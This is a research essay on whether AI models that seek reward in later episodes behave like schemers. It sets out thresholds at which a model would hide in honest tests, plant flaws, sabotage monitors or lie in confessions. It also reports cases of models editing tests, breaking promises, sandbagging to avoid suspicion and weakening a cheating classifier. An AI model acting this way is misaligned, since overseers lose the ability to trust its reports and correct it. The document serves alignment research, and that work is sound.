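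Defenders of the classification can accept all this, but they can't then infer that the model is safe because it seeks reward. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls schemers far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, partly because the misaligned preferences of fitness-seekers are probably more limited in resources and time. The point about time doesn't apply to a model that wants reward over all time.

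Defenders can still claim that the target helps to predict what the model will do, but only if they know what the model counts as reward. Cotra lists several possibilities, including the number in Magma's records, the score that people enter and their belief that Alex is doing well. These would lead to different behaviour if Alex could change the records without changing anyone's mind.

When developers know what a model is pursuing, they can use that knowledge to change its incentives. In the confession example, the model lies to protect future points. If developers credibly promised to replace those points after an honest confession, the model would lose its reason to lie. For a model whose goal is paperclips, the same promise would matter only as a way to stay in use.

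## The view that it is an intermediate or mixed case

Many beyond-episode seekers count as schemers if models are sorted by their plans, but all of them count as reward-seekers if models are sorted by their final goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, sorts models by where the thing they want falls in the process by which training shapes them. Under its definitions, a beyond-episode seeker has something in common with both schemers and reward-seekers.

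### From an action to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris start from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that affect its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach for trash when it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. One could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. Some patterns favour whatever actions they predict will bring about a particular outcome, and Mallen and Shlegeris call these patterns motivations. An AI can have several motivations at once.

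Their example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgements. In simplified form, the chain of causes runs like this:

action → test results and reward-model score → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → long-run effects

The agent writes code, and the tests and the reward model determine its reward. The training algorithm then strengthens the patterns that favoured writing that code, in proportion to the reward. Patterns that are strong enough after training shape what the agent does once the company deploys it. Those actions have further effects, which might include more power for the AI or, much later, more paperclips.

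One can predict whether training favours a motivation by finding its target on the chain and asking whether competently pursuing that target would also strengthen the motivation. A model that wants paperclips in the long run needs influence in deployment to make them, so it writes high-scoring code, and training reinforces its desire for paperclips. A model that wants to pass only the correct tests gets less reward than it would if it also satisfied the faulty ones.

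An agent may want something that can rise with reward but does not itself affect training, such as a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If its best option is to pass more tests, the logged number and the real reward rise together, and training strengthens the motive. But training does not strengthen the motive if the agent can get the number it wants by editing the log, leaving the reward used in training unchanged. How strongly training favours such a motive therefore depends on the options available to the agent.

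Mallen and Shlegeris define fitness-seekers as models that want influence in deployment for its own sake, or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers value influence only as a means to something it would bring about. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one doesn't mention power, though Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek power because it helps with almost any long-term goal. They also describe "kludges", bundles of narrower motives, such as satisfying faulty tests and pleasing the reward model, that can together earn full reward.

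All of these motives can produce the same behaviour in training. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), explains why the motive still matters. A capable model that cheats on tests because it wants reward may find new ways to get reward when it has new options, whereas one that cheats out of habits fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy it has never needed.

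The simple chain leaves out the tests that companies run before they decide whether to release a model. These tests give a model's actions a second way to affect its influence, through what developers notice. An honest test may expose a model that wants only reward, while a schemer or a model that wants to be deployed has a reason to look good. The chain also leaves out how a model's wants might change as it reflects on its goals. Mallen thinks such reflection could be the main cause of AI motivations.

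### Where later reward falls

Mallen and Shlegeris do not say where a beyond-episode reward-seeker belongs, but one can work it out by repeating the chain for each episode. In the ten-episode example, the reward for the first episode comes before the first update, and the reward for the second comes between the first and second updates. A model in its first episode may therefore get later reward by surviving selection, which puts that reward in the same position as a schemer's goal. But each later reward also feeds its own update, so it is the same kind of thing that a fitness-seeker wants.

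Whether such a model is a fitness-seeker or a schemer depends on which act of selection one has in mind. Mallen and Shlegeris focus on influence in deployment, though they allow any other moment at which one wants to predict a model's motives. If that moment is the day of the model's release, all ten training episodes come before it, and a model that wants a high total over them is a fitness-seeker. A model that wants high scores for its work after release is aiming at something beyond selection, so it fits their definition of a schemer. A model that wants reward over all time has both aims.

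A model that seeks later reward also depends less than a paperclip-seeker on training preserving its motive. In the simple chain, a paperclip-seeker gets no paperclips unless training preserves its influence. A beyond-episode seeker could lose its influence and still get much of what it wants, because an on-episode seeker that replaced it would also try to score well. Suppose copies that help one another average 0.7 points per episode, while copies that look after only their own scores average 0.5. Over nine later episodes, the original model could expect 6.3 points if its motive survived and 4.5 if it did not. Losing its motive would therefore leave it with about 71% of the later reward, provided it counted the changed model's reward as its own.

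This suggests that a beyond-episode seeker has less reason than a typical schemer to protect its motives from training. It has more reason to do so if it doesn't identify with the model that training would turn it into, or if developers would respond to discovering it by retiring the whole model family.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a trend in which models tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice the further along the chain their target lies. If the trend holds, a beyond-episode seeker should fall between an on-episode seeker and a classic schemer. But the trend comes from reasoning about idealised cases, and nobody has measured it.

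### Comparison with influence-seekers

The influence-seeker may also be an intermediate case. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the version that wants influence in deployment as the fitness-seeker that "most blurs into scheming". Like the beyond-episode reward-seeker, it will give up reward now for something later.

| | Beyond-episode reward-seeker | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|
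| What it wants | High scores for every copy it counts as itself | For its own patterns of thought to keep shaping the AI's behaviour |
| For how long | Anything from a few episodes to all time | Usually the current round of selection or the deployment |
| What it would give up reward now for | A larger total of reward later | A better chance of selection, even if no reward follows |

A beyond-episode reward-seeker and an influence-seeker would often act alike, since a model usually has to stay in use to keep getting rewards. Both might refuse a high reward in an honest test if taking it would lead developers to retrain them. Telling them apart would require separating reward from influence. If developers offered to replace the model with a successor that thinks quite differently but gets full marks on every task, an influence-seeker would refuse, while a reward-seeker that counted the successor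 as itself would accept. An offer to keep the model in use unchanged but never score it again would satisfy only the influence-seeker.

The training algorithm can also make the choice that maximises reward differ from the one that maximises influence. Many algorithms limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20%. Redwood Research notes that, beyond some point, a higher reward therefore brings no further reinforcement. Suppose that point is a reward of 2, and a model can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a 5% chance of 30. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 1.5. But a reward of 30 reinforces the model's behaviour no more than a reward of 2 would, so the gamble is worth only 5% of 2, or 0.1, to an influence-seeker, which would choose the certain reward. Reward-seekers of either kind would gamble if nothing later depended on the choice.

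An influence-seeker is also more selfish than a model that values every copy's reward. It may not care whether other patterns of thought in the same AI flourish. It might still cover up another copy's misbehaviour if it thought developers might respond by withdrawing the whole model.

### Models with more than one motive

A model might also be intermediate because it has several goals at once, like an employee who both enjoys good reviews and needs the money. Carlsmith finds such mixed models fairly plausible, especially if AI goals turn out to be messy. But if training strongly optimizes for reward, it will tend to weaken any goal that doesn't closely track reward on the training tasks.

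In the discussion under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant worries that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce a mixture of short-term and long-term ones. Another agrees, but replies that the argument shows only that this might happen.

Motives can also vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that was inclined to cheat for reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. They also mention Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, which schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own harmlessness in others, but rarely schemed elsewhere. A model might care about later reward when it works on a long project with other copies of itself, but only about the current score when it answers a single question.

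Carlsmith asks whether a model would do the things that make schemers dangerous, rather than trying to give every mixture its own class. He breaks this question into whether the model would pretend to be well behaved in an honest test, whether it would have a reason to support a takeover that happens after its episode, and whether it would sandbag or undermine safety work early on.

A model might value a point of reward now at 1 and a point in any later episode at 0.05. In an honest test, developers offer it 1 point for a harmful action and 0 for refusing, and they will retire it if it accepts. If it is not retired, it expects 0.7 points in each later episode. With nine episodes to come, that later reward is worth only 0.315 to it now, so it takes the offer and reveals itself. It still takes the offer with 28 episodes to come, but with 29 the later reward is worth slightly more than 1, so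 it refuses.

A model that seeks reward in future episodes would have some reason to support a later takeover if it expected the winners to reward it. But it would rarely give up much current reward for this, so whether it helps depends on whether it would lose reward now by doing so. It could lose nothing if, for example, it were monitoring another copy of itself and saw an attack too subtle for developers to recognise even if the model reported it.

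For sabotage, the calculation for a pure beyond-episode seeker needs one change. If $w$ is the weight on later reward, sabotage pays when

$$g - p\,(v+g) > \frac{c}{wN}$$

where, as before, $c$ is the reward lost now, $N$ the number of later episodes, $v$ the usual reward in each, $g$ the gain per episode and $p$ the chance of getting caught and retired. Suppose sabotage would add 0.01 points to every later episode and carry no risk. If it costs a full point now, a model with a weight of 0.05 needs more than 2,000 later episodes to make it worthwhile, compared with 100 for a model that values all reward equally. If it costs a hundredth of a point, more than 20 are enough. If it costs nothing, one is enough, and so is any weight above zero.

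Redwood Research makes the same contrast for fitness-seekers with a slight desire for long-term power. It expects that desire to matter little in honest tests, where it would have to outweigh a large immediate reward. The desire could matter much more for early undermining, because a model may find chances to plant a flaw with little risk to its score. The model's desire for immediate reward may not prevent this, since that reward doesn't depend on whether someone finds the flaw next year. Redwood also thinks a slight long-term motive could make a monitor more likely to let attacks through.

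A slight desire for later reward should be somewhat less dangerous than a slight desire for power. The weight $w$ affects how much current reward the model would give up, but not how much risk to its later reward it would accept. The earlier limit of a 1.4% chance of getting caught therefore still holds, even when sabotage wouldn't reduce current reward. By contrast, a slight desire to disempower humans could make a much higher risk worth taking.

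### Does a middle category hide a sharp change?

One could object that "intermediate" suggests intermediate behaviour, even though a small difference in motives can completely change what a model does. Suppose there are 100 later episodes in the honest test above. A model that weights later reward at 1.4% takes the offer, and one that weights it at 1.5% refuses and stays hidden. Both are accurately described as mostly on-episode seekers, but that description omits what developers most need to know. The same model can also switch between these behaviours while its motives stay the same. It might reveal itself in a test when it expects few further episodes, then conceal itself after release, when it expects thousands.

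The reply is that no single threshold separates reward-seekers from schemers, because each choice has its own threshold. The thresholds below assume the same 100 later episodes and the sabotage that adds 0.01 to each.

| Choice | Weight on later reward at which the model acts like a schemer |
|---|---|
| Plant a flaw at no cost and no risk | Anything above zero |
| Plant a flaw at a cost of 0.01 points | Above 1% |
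| Turn down 1 point in an honest test | Above about 1.4% |
| Plant a flaw at a cost of 1 point | Above 100% |

A model with a weight of 5% would act like a schemer in the first three cases and like an on-episode seeker in the last. Calling it either a "schemer" or a "reward-seeker" would therefore lead to some wrong predictions about its behaviour. The Redwood post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* suggests that slight shifts towards wanting later reward would barely change a model's actions within an episode. This is true of most choices, because a slight shift matters only when the model is already close to a threshold. Real models choose their outputs partly at random, so a switch might first appear as a gradual rise in how often they conceal something.

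The reply successfully defends the category, but the objection still counts against using the category as a safety rating. A model that reveals itself in an honest test has shown that its stake in later episodes is small compared with what that test offered, but it could still plant a flaw when doing so means giving up nothing.

Slight motives matter most when a model has already secured the reward it wants now. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares a person's easily satisfied need for oxygen with their limitless wish to make the world better. Someone with both is never fully satisfied. Likewise, a model guaranteed full marks on its current task loses no reward by acting on a slight desire for more reward later. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving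 models what they want when it is easy to provide, unless this would substantially risk making them more ambitiously misaligned.

The outcome also depends on the model's other motives. Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeker with some good motives might do better safety research once it believes that nobody is training it, because those motives then have more influence on its work. If a model also has a slight wish to be honest, that wish could outweigh its slight wish for later reward, and the model would then leave the flaw out even though it would lose nothing by planting it.

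## Whether trained models aim at reward at all

A model can't aim for reward in later episodes unless it aims for reward at all, and some researchers doubt that training usually gives models this aim.

### Turner's argument

The best-known argument for doubting that trained models aim at reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He thinks reinforcement learning generally will not produce such agents.

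In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that got the trash into the bin, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates, and it could press the button itself. But its training has never strengthened the thought "do this because it leads to a button press", so Turner sees no reason for it to act on that thought. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button instead. This is a kind of goal-guarding, but here it works against reward-seeking.

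Turner argues that developers who select agents for high reward won't necessarily end up with agents that want it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects equally.

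Textbooks contain proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but these proofs assume that the agent explores thoroughly. Turner points out that an algorithm that met the proofs' conditions could make a person cross the world for cocaine, if cocaine was rewarding enough. People who never try the drug never learn to seek it, and real AI systems also leave most of their options untried.

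In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. This excludes systems that predict the reward of each plan and pick the best one, which aim at reward by design. The argument seems to apply to language models, since companies often train them with policy gradients, but Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. He also expected a weak desire for reward to appear alongside stronger motives. As the earlier sabotage example showed, a weak desire may be enough to affect a model's behaviour when the model gives up nothing by acting on it.

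### Why language models may be different

A small calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose a model starts each task in one of two ways. With probability $p$ it thinks about what the grader will score, which earns $R_g$ on average. Otherwise it just tries to do the task, which earns $R_t$. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of $p$, the expected policy-gradient push on $\theta$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[p\,R_g + (1-p)\,R_t\big] = p\,(1-p)\,(R_g - R_t)$$

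If the model never thinks about the grader, $p$ is zero and training has nothing to strengthen, as with Turner's robot. If it occasionally does, and earns more reward when it does, training strengthens the habit, though slowly at first. With a reward difference of 0.05, the push toward the habit is about 0.0005 when $p$ is 1% and 0.0125 when $p$ is 50%, or about 25 times as strong.

Language models learn about reinforcement learning and reward-seeking AI systems from text before they receive any reward. Turner has since accepted this point and no longer argues that thoughts about reward would come too late to shape a model's main goals. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

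The other factor is the difference in reward, which is zero in the example with the red object because a model that wants the goal earns as much reward as one that wants reward. The difference is positive wherever graders have the blind spots Cotra describes. Højmark and colleagues add that tracking the grader works in many environments, so training on each of them could strengthen the same habit, whereas only one kind of task would strengthen a trick specific to it. Turner had already raised this possibility, but he answered that varied training selects just as hard for doing the rewarded activities.

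The difference can also shrink during training, because thinking about the grader brings less extra reward as a model gets better at its tasks or learns a separate trick for each faulty test. So we can't use the calculation to predict how far the habit would spread in practice.

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. This doesn't prove that they want reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates two things that people call reward hacking. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. The two often coincide, but a model might learn to flatter its graders without cheating on any stated task. Neither requires a desire for reward. A model that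 writes in the expected answers may want reward, or it may have learned that finishing a task means passing the tests.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One can test whether a model is following its grader by changing what it believes the grader wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The simplest way is to describe the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognising such a test and then submitting the code that the user would prefer.

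The researchers instead put the belief into the model's weights. A language model writes fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief is true. The researchers then train the model under study to predict this text, much as it learned from real text in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. Each belief uses about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens.

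Most of the experiments use harmless choices in Python code. A program can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors gracefully or stop as soon as one occurs. Neither option in each pair is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

The first version of the method failed because, when the documents described only one party's preference, the model assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented EU law that favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and switched to comprehensions. A model that aimed to please users might likewise infer that users like whatever graders reward.

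So Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. In one copy of the model they implant the belief that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In a second copy they implant the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. Because of the logarithms, a small change near 0% or 100% can count as much as a larger change in the middle. For example, going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, and so does going from 50% to 84%. The grader is set against users, OpenAI's leadership (which represents the developer), and EU law (which should matter little to a model writing code).

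### Checking the method on models with known aims

To check that their method didn't find reward-seeking in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model whom to please, kept the attempts in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal. Then they trained the model on the edited attempts.

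On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of the three organisms was built to please. For instance, the organism built to please graders used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed. On three other kinds of task, the method still worked for the organisms built to please graders and leadership, but the one built to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on all three, averaged over the three style choices.

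The researchers attribute this failure to the model organism. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on every kind of task, but not always far enough to reverse that preference. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at ranking whom the model most wants to please. The organisms may also have learned only a superficial habit from a small amount of training, which would make them a poor guide to a model with a settled desire for reward.

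### The o3 results

The main experiment uses four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run included only capability training, not safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies to cover every combination of party pair, style choice and direction, then tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

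Averaged over these tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to each of the three other parties between the early checkpoint and the late one, with a probability that rounds to 100%. The differences in influence among the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that training did not simply make the model more responsive to any authority.

The growth varied across tasks. It was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. On a set of longer programming exercises, in which the model uses tools over several steps, the probability of growth was only 60 to 81%. On coding tasks that include an ethical dilemma, the grader almost certainly gained relative to EU law but probably lost relative to users. In ten further tasks with a moral or safety conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, the probability of growth was above 95% in 20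 of the 30 comparisons. The researchers don't know why the tasks differ. On some tasks, the model may think less about graders or may not recall the documents.

The most striking result comes from the promise task, in which the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use it. The model must then break its promise or leave the work unfinished. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

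| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second task, in which a model can falsify safety reports, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Most of the effect comes from the other copy, which became honest once it believed that honesty scores well. That copy usually gave up the task to do what the grader rewards, even though it believed that its developer's leadership wanted the task finished. This is close to choosing reward without the task, as in Turner's definition. The evidence is ambiguous, because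 a model may also value keeping promises, and documents full of talk about honesty may make that value more salient. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest than before.

In one transcript, a user asks a late checkpoint for an odd number, but attached data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model ignores the user to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. The model might also have treated the attached data as a further instruction.

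### Models trained to cheat

If cheating makes models care about graders in general, the method should detect it. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding problems where only passing the tests counted. Both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues did not help train them, so the models serve as an independent check.

Training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. These figures are for the choice between comprehensions and loops on the short Python tasks. Across the other styles and tasks, the cheating models also generally favoured the grader more than the originals did, though Kimi did not on the promise task. Redwood's researchers had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly,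 which fits its larger increase.

The documents never mention editing tests, so learning to edit tests can't by itself explain why the models changed their coding style for the grader. Something broader must have changed, though it may not be a desire for reward itself. A model could have learned that doing the job means satisfying the checker, and then done whatever it believed would achieve that.

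### Doubts about the method

The later o3 checkpoint may simply make more use of what it read. On the ten added tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' content in about 11% of the longest fifth of its reasoning texts, compared with 1% for the early one. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly, and the probability that the grader's pull grew was still at least 99.7%. However, this filter keeps at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on each of the ten added tasks, and none on several of them.

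Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, which also appears when the researchers compare texts of similar length. Alternatively, a model with more experience of training may find it easier to believe that graders care about quotation marks than that company leaders do. But when asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every party, including the grader. The researchers treat this as weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much it absorbed from it. They have not tried replacing the grader's opponent with an official Python style guide, a test that would show whether late checkpoints favour graders in particular or anything closely connected with programming.

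Side effects of the extra training are a more basic concern, because the conclusions are about the original model but the measurements come from altered copies. Some copies produced garbled text, which the researchers excluded, but including it did not change the trend in o3. The organisms also lost part of what they had learned. In a separate set of conflicts, they sided with the party they were built to please 67 to 72% of the time before training on the documents and 37 to 46% afterwards, though they still favoured that party over the others. After this training, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the tests in 2% of attempts, no more often than the ordinary version. It still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the ordinary version. It mostly did this by adding a special case to its program.

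Comparing two copies removes side effects that are the same in both, but not those that differ between checkpoints. For example, the documents might erase more of what the early checkpoint had learned than of what the late one had. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and altered models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, which would help show how much else had changed.

Chance seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers repeated one experiment five times with overlapping samples of documents, the final rates differed by at most four points. But the o3 trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, that result would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

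### Signs in newer models

Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports published with each major model to describe how it was tested. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it. Anthropic called the growth of such reasoning the most concerning trend in that model's training. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

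Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that the model was concerned with what its overseers would think and gave up some of its score to avoid attention. A model that cared only about the current score might do the same if it expected a suspicious grader to give it no credit.

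Written reasoning is ambiguous evidence about motives. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be expressing a goal, talking loosely about doing well, or echoing stories about AI systems. Claude Fable 5's internal activity provides more direct evidence. It distinguished training environments that were easy to cheat from those that were not, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did. This still doesn't show that reward is its goal, since a model whose goal is to complete a task also benefits from knowing how others will judge the result.

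Together, these findings make it hard to argue that language models learn their tasks without taking the grader into account. They support a weaker claim than the one Turner disputed, which was that models care primarily about reward for its own sake.

### Testing why a model wants reward, and for how long

The o3 results fit terminal and instrumental reward-seeking equally well, since either kind of model would follow a change in what the grader rewards. The experiments also can't show how many episodes a model cares about, because each choice affected the score on the current task and the documents did not link that choice to any later score.

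The researchers have proposed a test for the instrumental kind. They would change what the model believes will happen if it pleases or displeases the grader, rather than what the grader rewards. One copy of the model would get documents in which graders can affect whether it achieves its long-term goals, and the other would get documents in which they can't. Only a model that wants approval for its own sake should keep trying to please graders in the second case.

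By itself, this would not distinguish a beyond-episode reward-seeker from a schemer, since both care about what happens after grading. A variant could change the model's beliefs about later reward specifically. Suppose a model can leave notes for later tasks as tables or bullet points, and the format doesn't affect its current score. One copy learns from documents that tables raise the scores of later tasks, while bullet points help later users more. A second copy learns the reverse.

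| Kind of model | Which format it should choose |
|---|---|
| On-episode reward-seeker | Neither consistently |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker | The one that raises later scores |
| Model that wants to help users | The one that users find more helpful |
| Schemer that wants paperclips | The one that raises later scores, if those scores affect its influence |

A further pair of copies would learn that nobody uses the later scores for training or for deciding which model to keep. This would separate the beyond-episode seeker from the schemer, because only the seeker would still have a reason to raise those scores.

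To measure how much the model values later reward, the experiment could make the format that raises later scores lower the current one. Suppose the format loses 0.1 points now and adds 0.01 points to each of $N$ later tasks. A model that values all reward equally should choose it once $N$ is above 10. If the model chooses it only when $N$ is above 200, it values a point of later reward at about a twentieth of a point now. Other documents could specify whether the same running copy, other copies or a successor will do the later tasks, which would show whose reward the model counts as its own.

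The model would have to believe that the choice won't affect its weights. Otherwise, a beyond-episode seeker might pick the format with the higher current score to guard its goals. The beliefs are also more complicated than a preference for double quotes, and models already failed to recall simple beliefs on harder tasks. When the team taught Kimi K2.5 that high scores would lead developers to remove some of its abilities, the model sometimes concluded that developers had already removed them and performed badly for that reason. Researchers would therefore need to try the test first on a model organism trained to value later reward. If the test missed that motive, a negative result on another model would be weak evidence that the motive was absent.

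## Whether concern for later reward would arise and survive training

Even if reinforcement learning makes a model seek reward, it favours models that care only about reward in the current episode over those that also care about later episodes, whenever the two act differently. A model that cares about later reward could still survive training if that concern seldom reduced its reward in the current episode, or if it learned to hide the concern.

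The March 2026 Redwood Research post on the two kinds of reward-seeker describes a model that begins reinforcement learning with a broad idea of whose reward matters. When acting on that idea lowers its score in some episodes, the model either loses the idea or learns to conceal it.

### Starting with a broad sense of self

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model is trained on a lot of text about AI systems, most of which treats a model as a single thing with a single name. A news article might report that Claude passed an exam, without mentioning that one of many thousands of copies took it. Companies then often train a consistent character into the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants, aims to provide "a stable foundation of identity" based on limits that every copy shares. If this training comes before most of the reinforcement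 learning, the model may already take "my reward" to mean every copy's reward when it first aims for reward.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If reward-seeking developed as a trait of that character, it might well extend past the end of a conversation, since the same character appears in every conversation.

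Experiments on how models prefer to describe themselves partly support the idea of a broad starting point. *Models differ in identity propensities* reports an experiment in which 13 models were told only their name and that they were AI assistants, then rated fuller descriptions that they might switch to. Eleven gave their highest rating to the description that identified them with a character, meaning a lasting pattern of behaviour. The description that identified them with the current conversation was the least attractive. But when models were assigned one of the fuller descriptions at the start, they chose to keep it in 75 to 96% of trials. Models assigned the conversation description rated it 4.95 out of 5, and models assigned the character description rated theirs 4.96.

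So the default seems broad but easy to change. However, these models had already finished their training, and preferring a description is different from valuing another copy's reward. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on self-models in AI systems, gives some evidence that the descriptions affect behaviour. In its experiments, telling a model to draw the boundary of its self differently could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

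More direct evidence comes from the model that sabotaged research into cheating. Its training used environments taken from the training of real products. Researchers then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating and other worrying reasoning. In its reasoning, the model worked out how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious. The classifier would not be applied to the current episode, so a model seeking reward only in that episode had nothing to gain from weakening it and might have lost reward if anyone had checked the work.

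This is a single transcript. Researchers could check whether the model was simply hostile to safety work by telling it that only another company would use the classifier, on unrelated models. A hostile model might still sabotage the classifier, but a model that wanted easy reward for its own copies would have no reason to.

### Two routes to a longer horizon

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Such a goal may arise for reasons unrelated to gaming training and survive because it earns enough reward. Or training may extend the time horizon of an existing goal because the extended goal leads the model to game training and so score better. His example of the second route is a model with a short-term curiosity that sometimes distracts it from its task. If training extended this curiosity to all time, the model would have a reason to please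 its trainers now so that it could explore the universe later.

The second route makes little sense for a model that already seeks reward on the episode. Such a model is trying to score well, so a longer horizon would not make it try harder and could give it reasons to accept a lower score. If beyond-episode reward-seekers exist, they more likely arose through the first route, for instance from a broad sense of self.

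Carlsmith is unsure that the second route works even for other goals. Training changes a model in small steps that must each improve its reward, and making a model's curiosity slightly longer-term may not lead to any gaming. He asks whether a tiny change to the connections in a man's brain could make him work for the distant future instead of wanting to spend time with his family. It seems not, but Carlsmith does not rule the route out, because people have wrongly had the same intuition about whether eyes could evolve.

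He is more hopeful about stopping goals that arise by the first route. If a model wants gold coins for all time, developers can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because afterwards it may refuse the offer to avoid being changed. Developers may have little time to do this with a model that seeks reward, because it already knows that something is scoring it, though it may not yet realise that its choices will change its weights.

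### When episodes affect one another

Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. Training would penalise this model for its concern with the future. A beyond-episode reward-seeker would solve the problem, because caring about later episodes does not reduce its reward when episodes are independent.

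According to the Redwood post, most reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks had no interaction between episodes as of early 2026. The post predicts that this will change, and its main example is training models to confess. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI does this. After answering a request, the model writes a second output that reports whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't change the reward for the answer. A beyond-episode seeker may still lie to protect a trick, as in the earlier confession example. Even if developers never used confessions to remove such tricks, they could find it hard to convince the model of that.

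The penalty for lying in training depends on the judge. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty earns more reward even when lies fool the judge half the time, provided that the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 point, and the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and 50% of lies. Lying then earns 0.4 points less on average. But suppose lying also protects a trick worth 0.1 points on each later task. A model that took into account its reward on more than four such tasks would then lie.

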